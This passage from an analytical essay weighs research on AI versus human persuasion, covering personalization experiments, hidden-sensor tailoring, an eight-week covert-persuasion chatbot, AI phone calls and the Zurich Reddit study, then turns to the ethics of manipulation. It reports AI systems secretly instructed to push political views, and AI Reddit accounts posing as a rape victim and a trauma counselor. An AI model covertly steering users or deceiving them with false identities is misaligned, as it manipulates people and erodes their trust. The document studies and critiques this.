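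A fair comparison needs four groups: an AI and a human persuader, each with and without the same information about the listener. If an experiment compares an AI that has a voter's profile with a person who knows nothing about her, it changes two things at once. With all four groups, researchers can calculate how much each persuader gains:

- AI gain = shift caused by an AI with the information − shift caused by an AI without it
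- Human gain = shift caused by a person with the information − shift caused by a person without it

If personalization makes AI and human persuaders each 3 points more persuasive, the gap between them stays the same. Personalization gives a new reason to doubt the first premise of the parity argument only if the AI gains more.

Persuaders can tailor a message to a person's demographic profile, her personality, what she says during a conversation, or signals she doesn't know anyone is reading. They can also appeal to her values without changing them, for example by telling a religious person that giving is a duty to God. Researchers have mostly measured whether tailoring changes attitudes, donations or preferences between advertisements, not whether it changes values.

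### GPT-4 and people with the same profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports the main experiment with all four groups. In 600 short written debates, 900 Americans debated either another participant or GPT-4, arguing a side the researchers picked at random. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, lists topics ranging from whether to keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

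The table shows the odds of higher agreement with the opponent's side after the debate, relative to a debate between two people without data. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Opponent | Without the participant's data | With the data |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.23) |
| GPT-4 | 1.22 (0.84 to 1.77) | 1.81 (1.26 to 2.61) |

GPT-4 with the data therefore had 81% higher odds than a human without it, which amounts to a gain of at most about 15 percentage points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people end up on the opponent's side after debating a person, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.81 gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44%, a gain of 14 percentage points. On the five-point scale, the researchers estimate an average difference of 0.36 points (0.12 to 0.60), or 9% of the scale's range.

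The researchers also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, ties aside. This figure compares separate listeners, because GPT-4 and a person never competed over the same one. If a random participant whose GPT-4 opponent had the data and a random participant whose human opponent did not end up with different levels of agreement, the one who debated GPT-4 will have the higher level 64.4% of the time. The figure is the odds ratio of 1.81 converted to a probability (1.81 divided by 2.81).

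Neither number measures what personalization adds, because the persuader changes along with the information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misleadingly presents the 81.2% as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data". The correct comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. GPT-4 with the data had 48.7% higher odds, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The original article called this difference significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error behind that figure and reported a p value of 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). They now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage only to personalization.

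The most useful comparison for the parity argument is between GPT-4 and human opponents who had the same data. GPT-4's odds were about 2.1 times a human's (1.81 divided by 0.84), and the published intervals imply a range of roughly 1.4 to 3.3. An ordinary person with the same six facts would therefore not have matched GPT-4 in these debates. It is less certain that GPT-4 made better use of the facts. The data multiplied its odds by about 1.8 times as much as they multiplied a human's, but the interval for that figure extends to about 1, which would mean the data had the same effect on both.

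The human debaters may have gained nothing from the data partly because they had no extra time to use it. They had four minutes to write an opening argument and three for each later stage, with or without a profile. Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI in about three debates out of four, but their beliefs about their opponent seem to explain little of its lead, which fell only from 81% to 70% when the researchers adjusted for those beliefs.

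Participants tended to become more attached to the side they had argued for in every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with access to their profiles. Avoiding this reaction was part of the personalized GPT-4's effect. It is unclear how GPT-4 used the profiles. Its writing style was about the same with and without them, and the researchers suspect that it chose different issues to raise.

### Donation appeals for the right and the wrong reader

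Two experiments on donations found no clear difference between how much personalization helped AI-written appeals and how much it helped human-written ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg analyzed data from 658 Americans in one experiment and 642 in another. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. One post from each source was generic, one suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited somebody very different. For example, an older, conservative, religious man might see a post meant for a young, liberal, nonreligious woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

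In the first experiment, students trained in the behavioral sciences wrote the human posts. The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%, a difference of 0.15 cents. In the second experiment, members of the public wrote the human posts. Although they addressed people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes, the AI's lead was larger, with the average AI post receiving 13.3% of the bonus and the average human post 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant.

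Accurately tailored posts did not significantly outperform generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, accurate tailoring raised donations from 11.1% of the bonus to 13.7%, while posts tailored to the wrong reader received 11.0%. The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between AI and human writers in either experiment. Caffier and colleagues planned the first experiment to have about an 85% chance of detecting a small difference of this kind, but they didn't run an equivalence test, so the gains from tailoring could still differ slightly between AI and human writers.

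In the second experiment, readers rated the AI's posts less persuasive when they were tailored to someone else, a difference that did not appear in the donations. The AI's posts averaged 4.94 out of 7 when generic, 4.93 when tailored to the reader and 4.55 when tailored to someone else. The human posts averaged 4.40, 4.53 and 4.44, with no significant differences. GPT-4.5 may have followed the assigned profile more literally than the human writers did, making it obvious to the wrong reader that the post was for someone else. That would give a campaign with poor data about its readers a reason to keep the AI's posts generic.

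These human writers knew only which of 24 types of reader they were addressing. A volunteer writing to her own neighbors knows much more about her readers, so the experiments can't show how persuasive she would be.

### Large studies with small gains

The largest studies of personalization had no human persuaders, but they measure more precisely how much AI gains from it. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 received between one and nine facts about each participant and wrote a message on one of four policy issues. Across the issues, tailored messages moved attitudes by 4.83 points, generic messages by 6.20, and messages based on false facts by 3.12. The difference between tailored and generic messages is not significant, and its p value implies an interval from about −3.6 to 0.9 points, so tailoring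 is unlikely to add more than 1 point. On sanctions against China, tailored messages were clearly less persuasive than generic ones, moving attitudes by 7.29 points compared with 11.94. Messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4's messages may also have relied on wrong assumptions about what particular groups believe, or on stereotypes that put readers off. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that it does not show that AI personalization can't work, since they had tested one model with one style of instruction. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that microtargeted AI messages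 on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about political issues, and they tried three ways of personalizing the conversation:

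- They added the participant's initial rating, and her written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information along with facts such as age, ideology and party.
- They used a second model, which knew all of this about the participant, to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

Personalization had a real but very small effect in these conversations. It added 0.43 points to the shift on average (0.22 to 0.64) and never more than 1 point. The 90% interval for this gain runs from about 0.25 to 0.61, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point. By comparison, telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

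This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 debates, which were too few to measure the AI gain precisely. Their estimate, converted very roughly to a 100-point scale, is about 6 points, with an interval from about 0 to 12.

Message length may also affect how much personalization helps. GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, and the donation posts could have at most 280 characters. A persuader with so little room can make only one or two arguments, and a profile may help it choose them well. In a longer conversation, a model can present enough arguments that at least one is likely to suit the listener even without a profile. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why accurate tailoring failed to help in the first donation experiment.

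### Personality, jobs and hobbies

Researchers may also have used the wrong information. People may not care much about their age or education, and a message that fits their personality might affect them more. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in experiments with 1,788 participants that messages by ChatGPT had more influence when they matched people's psychological profiles. Some of their outcomes were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, not changes in attitude. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had ChatGPT reword political advertisements to fit people's personalities, which made the advertisements slightly more persuasive.

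AI and human experts seem to be about equally good at tailoring advertisements to personality. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first compared advertisements that an AI and human experts had written for people high in openness or neuroticism. Participants with matching personalities preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. In a second experiment, the advertisements used general principles such as authority and scarcity, without tailoring, and participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. Those advertisements also had images, so the difference between the two results may have causes other than tailoring. A preference between two advertisements doesn't show that either would change an attitude or sell a product.

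Clumsy tailoring can backfire. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city's flood barriers and asked whether the city should set aside money for the risks, as experts recommended. GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts. It first told some participants that it would explain the arguments in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. The most persuasive version had a neutral tone and no tailoring. Few human persuaders would announce their tailoring, so the result may not apply to subtler kinds.

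Yazan and colleagues also describe how a missing control group can mislead. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, every chatbot received participants' preferences, and a later analysis suggested that personalization was the most effective strategy. When Lin and colleagues added an unpersonalized chatbot in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference.

### What the listener says in conversation

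Every real conversation involves some tailoring, because each side responds to the other. In the large British study, even the "unpersonalized" AI read everything the participant typed. The 0.43-point gain therefore measures the effect of knowing about participants in advance and excludes the effect of responding to what they say.

The second value could be larger. A conversation persuaded people more than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. But conversations lasted nine minutes on average and gave the model more chances to present evidence, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from responding to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to draw out participants' views before arguing, and others to appeal to their moral values. Both instructions worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.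 When Hackenburg and colleagues compared human persuaders with AI, the humans did no better with such approaches than with facts.

One way to test how well persuaders read a listener is to tell some persuaders what the listener wants and have others find out for themselves. An experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) used this kind of design with human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 model. However, the researchers assigned the listeners the preferences they acted on, and each of the four groups had only 35 to 62 usable conversations. A larger experiment using people's real attitudes would be a much better test of whether an AI or a person adapts more skillfully.

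Some chatbots now remember earlier conversations, as a friend would. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships every day for five days. One version of the AI remembered the previous days, another had a summary of a survey the participant had completed, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated contact than on personalization. The AI gave advice and had no position to promote, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about persuasion. But it shows how easily researchers could mistake an effect of familiarity for an effect of the AI's memory.

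None of these experiments included a persuader who knew the listener personally. A sister who has heard someone's worries about money for twenty years has information that no survey collects, and she may be the hardest human persuader for an AI to match.

### Signals the listener does not know about

An AI can also use information that the listener never chose to give. Wei, Qu and colleagues tested this in *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) with a virtual reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 participants had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the model received the measurements after each reply, along with instructions to infer the participant's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

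While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received the signals. Over all four conversations, including the two after the researchers revealed the sensing, participants shifted 0.57 points further (0.06 to 1.07) toward the chatbot's position with the signals than without them, also on a seven-point scale. They moved toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

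This is direct evidence that hidden tailoring can affect attitudes, but it comes from a very small sample at one university. The model also received the signals and the instructions to adapt together, so the participants' results can't separate their effects. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all the replies when the model had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone, so the signals seem to have changed what the model wrote.

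The advantage doesn't show that the model read people correctly. With the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, against 92% without them, and a more assertive style might have worked just as well on anyone. Researchers could check by secretly giving the model another person's heart rate. If the advantage remained, that would mean the model was not really tailoring its arguments to the listener.

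No human persuader took part, and a matched one would be hard to define. A salesperson can't measure a customer's pupils, but she can see a frown and hear a hesitation, which the chatbot couldn't do. An AI with sensors has different information from a person in the same room, but not necessarily more.

### Where tailoring might break the match

A good doctor explains the same treatment differently to an anxious patient and a skeptical one, and most people would think worse of a doctor who didn't. So tailoring arguments doesn't by itself distinguish an AI's influence from a person's. There is also no firm evidence that tailoring helps AI more than it helps people. The donation experiments found no significant difference in gains, and the GPT-4 debates found a borderline one. These results don't show that the gains are equal, which nobody has tested. AI was more persuasive than people in both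 the debates and the donation experiments, but mostly for reasons that may have little to do with tailoring.

How a persuader got its information may matter more than how much it has. A patient can think, "She's telling me this because I said I was afraid of needles", and discount the advice. If a persuader uses the patient's pulse to shape its argument, she can't do this unless she knows about it. Even knowing may not help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements tailored to personality, which kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

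Human persuaders also use hidden data. A campaign can give its canvassers a file on every voter. In an unannounced experiment on Reddit, AI accounts drew on users' posting histories, which a patient human could also have read. A defender of the parity argument could compare AI with a canvasser who has a secret file. That might save the first premise, but it makes the second harder to defend, since many people would object to what the canvasser is doing.

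No group of people could tailor messages to everyone at once at a cost similar to AI's. There is good evidence that AI can do it, since GPT-4 wrote Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored messages live as participants took the survey. The evidence that tailoring makes a difference is weaker, because the extra shift in opinion per person was very small in the largest studies. Whether the scale itself is objectionable is a matter of argument and may depend on what people are told.

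Suppose a campaign tells renters that a housing policy will lower rents and tells landlords that it will raise them. If it prints both claims on leaflets, a journalist or an opponent will soon put them side by side. A human campaign could make the same contradictory promises door to door, but many canvassers would have to take part, and any of them might reveal it. With an AI, perhaps only the operator could see all the conversations. This may be the strongest reason to think that tailoring makes AI and human persuaders no longer comparable, but no experiment supports it yet. The experiments on personalization measured how much each participant's views changed, so a campaign that contradicted itself could look harmless in their results. Researchers could have an AI campaign among many different people and check whether its messages contradict each other.

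Evidence that AI persuades people by exploiting their weaknesses is indirect at best. Simchon and colleagues warn of a "manipulation machine" that targets people's "unique vulnerabilities", but they tested advertisements matched to people's personalities, and a matched message need not exploit a weakness. A campaign can reassure an anxious person that a vaccine has passed its safety tests or frighten her with a rare side effect. Both messages suit her personality, but only the second exploits her anxiety. Finding that matched messages are more persuasive doesn't establish which kind the AI wrote or which kind would work better. Frightening her would also be wrong if a person did it, so the objection is to manipulation, whoever does it. But a friend who frightened her would know her well enough to see the harm, and would risk losing the friendship.

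## Field experiments and observation of deployed systems

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a stranger. Outside a study, people can ignore the message, hang up or change the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI can be more persuasive than expert humans once a conversation has begun, but it may still change fewer minds if people are less willing to talk to it.

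If people who ignore a persuader don't change their views, then:

average shift among everyone targeted = share who engage × average shift among those who engage

Laboratory experiments measure only the shift among people who engage. Suppose 2% of voters reply to texts from an AI, which moves them by 12 points, while 4% reply to a human volunteer, who moves them by 7 (invented numbers). The average shift across everyone texted is 0.24 points for the AI and 0.28 for the volunteer, so the volunteer has a slightly larger effect despite being much less persuasive in conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder.

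### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that people were using for their own purposes. They built a service resembling ChatGPT, with web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

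- A stealth group of 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- A control group of 1,106 people used the same service without those instructions.
- An overt group of 632 people also used the ordinary version, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their view of basic income.

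The AI had secret instructions to bring up basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. Someone asking about automation and jobs might read that regular payments to everyone are one idea under discussion, followed by a brief argument for them. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the topics. In the final survey, the stealth and control groups chatted about autumn instead of basic income.

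The table shows how far attitudes to basic income moved toward the side the AI argued, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share of people on the AI's side, yes-or-no item | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

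For the last row, the researchers turned answers about a payment of $1,500 a month into a yes-or-no vote, counting neutral answers as "no". The shifts in the middle row would be about 1 and 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The overt conversation was therefore roughly as effective as the AI conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments.

The stealth effect was barely statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up. Even the top of the interval corresponds to about 2.4 points out of 100, so the experiment is strong evidence against a large effect from this kind of hidden persuasion.

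### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

Basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the AI mention it. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggestions for conversations about money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention, but the AI had raised the topic in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

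Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it connects to everyday subjects such as work and personal finances. An AI had even fewer opportunities to bring up other political issues. On their service, 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

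The rarity of conversations in which the AI argued its assigned side explains only part of the tenfold gap between the stealth and overt effects. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one such conversation. Dividing the stealth effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for people who had such a conversation because of the instructions, which is still only a fifth of the overt effect.

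Timing probably explains some of the rest of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, but someone in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of having had a persuasive conversation was 0.14 standard deviations. These people may differ from others in how they used the service, but the pattern fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed. Velez and colleagues canceled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted.

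The stealth messages were also short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

More opportunities for persuasion did not produce a larger effect, but this is weak evidence that opportunities don't matter. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. If each conversation had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further, too little for this experiment to detect.

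A preliminary test on the same service suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the AI, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to be balanced. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further than the balanced one while the instructions were active. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 at the end of the study. Hidden persuasion had a clearer effect when the researchers supplied the topic.

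A company could raise political topics more often, but users might notice. Even this restrained version made participants slightly more likely to say that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). They still used it about as much as the control group did. Velez and colleagues contrast their approach with a blatant case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

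Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual, such as paying participants to use the service and choosing a policy on which few people have firm views. Other features made it harder. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, and the researchers changed only the AI's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to be more persuasive.

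### Political telephone calls

Typing slows human persuaders down, so a telephone call should give them a fairer chance against an AI. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in the journal *PNAS*, in which an AI telephoned about 4,300 American adults. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, led the research. In May and June 2025, the team recruited participants through a survey company and measured their attitudes to government spending on defense and on aid to the poor. The AI then called each person about one of these two issues.

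*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes an experiment with AI calls that lasted two to three minutes. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and the researchers used 14 synthetic voices. The AI asked what the person thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. On average, attitudes moved toward the AI's side, more on defense than on aid to the poor.

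The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a male voice would be more persuasive than a female one, and overall it was not. The research group's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. This exception comes from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing. The design resembles a label-swap experiment, since the AI's instructions stayed the same and only the apparent speaker changed.

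The calls are somewhat closer to real campaigning, but participants had agreed to take part and knew in advance they would be dealing with an AI. The experiment therefore can't show how many voters would stay on the line with an unexpected AI caller. It also had no human callers, although a trained canvasser could have made the same calls at about the same speaking speed.

### Secret AI accounts on Reddit

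A field experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich compared AI with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers secretly posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

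*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short summary of its results, describes the system. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before the account posted it, usually with a delay of about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The percentile columns compare each version's success rate with the rates of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

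| Commenter | Comments that earned a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that saw the post and guesses about the poster's age, politics and so on | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| AI trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| All human commenters | 2.7% | – | – |

The 2.7% is a weak human baseline because it includes every direct reply, even quick, low-effort remarks, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with experts is more useful but still not randomized, because human commenters chose which posts to answer and the researchers' system skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events.

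Missing data are another problem. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but more than half were later deleted and the researchers discarded them, leaving 478. Assuming the three groups were about equal in size, the AI's overall success rate was about 15%. If every comment on a discarded post had failed to earn a delta, that rate would fall to about 7%, which is still more than twice the human average. The deletions alone don't explain the AI's lead over the average commenter, but they could greatly change its ranking among experts.

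A delta also differs from a rating between 0 and 100. It records that a poster publicly acknowledged some change of view, which may have been small or temporary, and it doesn't measure values. Posters had come to the forum asking for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win the attention of uninterested people.

According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), some of the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The success rates therefore combine the effects of the arguments and the invented experiences. A human could have invented the same experiences, but few people would call that persuasion legitimate. For those comments, the second premise of the parity argument fails even if the first holds.

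The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but considered suppressing the results disproportionate. Reddit threatened legal action and called the work an "improper and highly unethical experiment", as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The researchers withdrew public access to their summary and, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, abandoned the study.

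Without a full paper, other researchers can't properly check how the discarded posts, the choice of topics or the false identities affected the results. The figures are reasonable evidence that AI comments could change minds on a real forum more often than a typical user's comments did, but they are too uncertain to show how large the advantage was or whether the AI was better than the forum's experts.

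Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow research ethics either. That is a good reason to study what a dishonest AI can do, but it doesn't help the parity argument, which needs a human who persuades legitimately.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

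The AI models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which most everyday users never give. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how models try to influence people without such instructions. They turned each of 40 popular Reddit posts, from forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, into a short question. Five AI models answered the questions in simulated conversations, with an AI also playing the user. The researchers then compared the answers with the most upvoted human comments on the same posts.

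An automated classifier found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and on their own or other ordinary people's experiences. On mental health questions, 53.1% of the AI replies used encouragement.

The near-universal rate for AI is less alarming than it looks because the classifier counted logical appeals and encouragement as persuasion, so an ordinary helpful explanation could qualify. A longer answer also has more room to include at least one technique. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human commenters had read the whole post, while the AI models had received a single sentence.

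The difference in style is more informative because it resembles what Bai and colleagues found when they asked AI and people to write political messages. People who bring everyday problems to an AI may therefore get more reasons and fewer personal stories than they would from other people, even when nobody told it to persuade them. But Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques and did not measure whether anyone's attitudes or values changed.

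### The dispute over missing real-world effects

AI has been persuasive in experiments, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for its effects in the 2026 midterm elections and in foreign influence operations and found almost none. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion", in which people have volunteered their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source.

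Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, yet they lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. These results are weak evidence about persuasion. An AI-generated advertisement can't respond to viewers, so it lacks much of what made conversations effective in the laboratory. An election result also has too many causes to reveal an effect of a point or two, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements.

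Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more useful because they measure how many people engaged. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI text messages. If everyone who replied moved by 12 points, the average shift among all targeted voters would be only 0.2 points. The campaign might have done better by targeting different voters, though. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* also reports that campaigns used AI texting to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

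The foreign operations also show little success. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. But that report appeared in 2024, before the newest models, and a successful secret operation is less likely to be caught and reported.

Linch largely agrees with Tadepalli about the present. Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects than to the experiments, and estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate covers much more than changing someone's mind in a chat, including building relationships and capturing attention, so it is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI leads in short text conversations. Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what current models could do, because researchers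 face practical and ethical limits on how hard they can try to persuade participants.

Velez and colleagues have stronger evidence than Tadepalli but draw a more cautious conclusion. They argue that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the risk to democracy, but that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. They also expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives. The disagreement depends partly on whether people will start bringing political questions to AI more often. People who already do tend to be the most politically engaged, and their attitudes are usually the hardest to change.

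This evidence reveals little about the gradual cultural change that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Such a change could come from millions of conversations about work, health and relationships, with no campaign behind them and no election in which to measure their effect. An eight-week experiment on one policy could easily miss it, and so could a search for successful propaganda.

### The missing human comparison

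The eight-week experiment comes closest to showing how much AI persuasion changes attitudes beyond the usual influences in people's lives, because all the groups could still read the news and talk to friends about basic income. If the hidden arguments had only replaced equally strong persuasion from other sources, the stealth and control groups would have ended up with the same attitudes. The difference of 0.034 standard deviations between them is therefore an estimate of the shift caused by the AI's hidden instructions.

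The experiment by Velez and colleagues doesn't test the first premise of the parity argument, because it had no human adviser who slipped the same arguments into everyday help. Velez and colleagues compare their stealth effect with the similarly small effects of campaign advertisements, but those advertisements try to change opinions of candidates and reach people in a very different way.

The same gap makes the campaign's 1.7% reply rate hard to interpret. It may be low because the texts came from an AI, or because voters ignore political texts from anyone. A campaign could find out by randomly assigning voters to receive texts from an AI, texts from human volunteers, or no texts. It would then need to survey all three groups about their attitudes, including the people who never replied.

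## Whether a match with human persuasion makes a shift legitimate

Suppose a voter reads an argument that a housing policy would lower rents, checks the figures, finds them sound and comes to support the policy. If she then learns that a chatbot wrote the argument, her reasons are still good. Someone who objects to her change of mind, but would have accepted it if a canvasser had written the argument, is applying two standards and should be able to explain why.

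This is the best case for the parity argument, and in particular for its third premise, that the difference between an AI source and a human source is not in itself morally relevant. McKenna gives a similar example in the draft *Sophistry on Steroids*. A chatbot offers someone good arguments for lower taxes on the rich, and after thinking about them, the person becomes less confident that those taxes should rise. McKenna finds nothing irrational in this, because the person is responding to new evidence.

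A critic could reply that most people can't check the figures, so they have to judge whoever provides them. McKenna accepts this but points out that people also lie and make mistakes. Whether a friend is a better guide than a chatbot to the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya depends on how well informed the friend is. If so, what matters is the source's reliability, and being human doesn't guarantee it.

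### Levy's parity principle

The closest precedent is Neil Levy's parity principle from neuroethics, the field that deals with the ethics of changing the brain. According to the principle, when someone changes a mind, whether her own or another person's, only the effect on the person matters morally, not the means. If a pill and a memory exercise had exactly the same effects on a student, the pill would be no more objectionable than the exercise.

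In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy makes a related claim, that an intervention in the brain is not especially problematic just because it is internal. The claim rests on the idea that a person's mental states can extend beyond the skull. The parity argument about persuasion doesn't need this idea, since AI and human persuaders both work from outside the skull.

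Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions in the brain bypass people's psychological capacities, and so produce mental states that people have less control over. This objection is weaker against an AI that argues than against a drug. A reader has to understand the AI's argument before it can persuade her, and she can reject it, just as she could if a person had written it.

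Levy's principle still doesn't imply that equal shifts are equally legitimate, because it concerns the whole effect on a person, and a rating from 0 to 100 measures only part of that effect. Two voters might both move from 40 to 52, one because she now understands how the policy would affect rents and the other because she has stopped trusting her own judgment. The second voter is worse off, even though both ratings changed by the same amount.

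The third premise is also easier to defend than Levy's principle. Someone can believe that the means of influence matter a great deal, for example that lying to people is worse than giving them evidence, and still think it makes no difference whether a person or an AI uses them.

### What counts as manipulation

Most people would agree that a shift is not legitimate if it came from manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its author revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into three groups:

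- Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by influencing her without her noticing.
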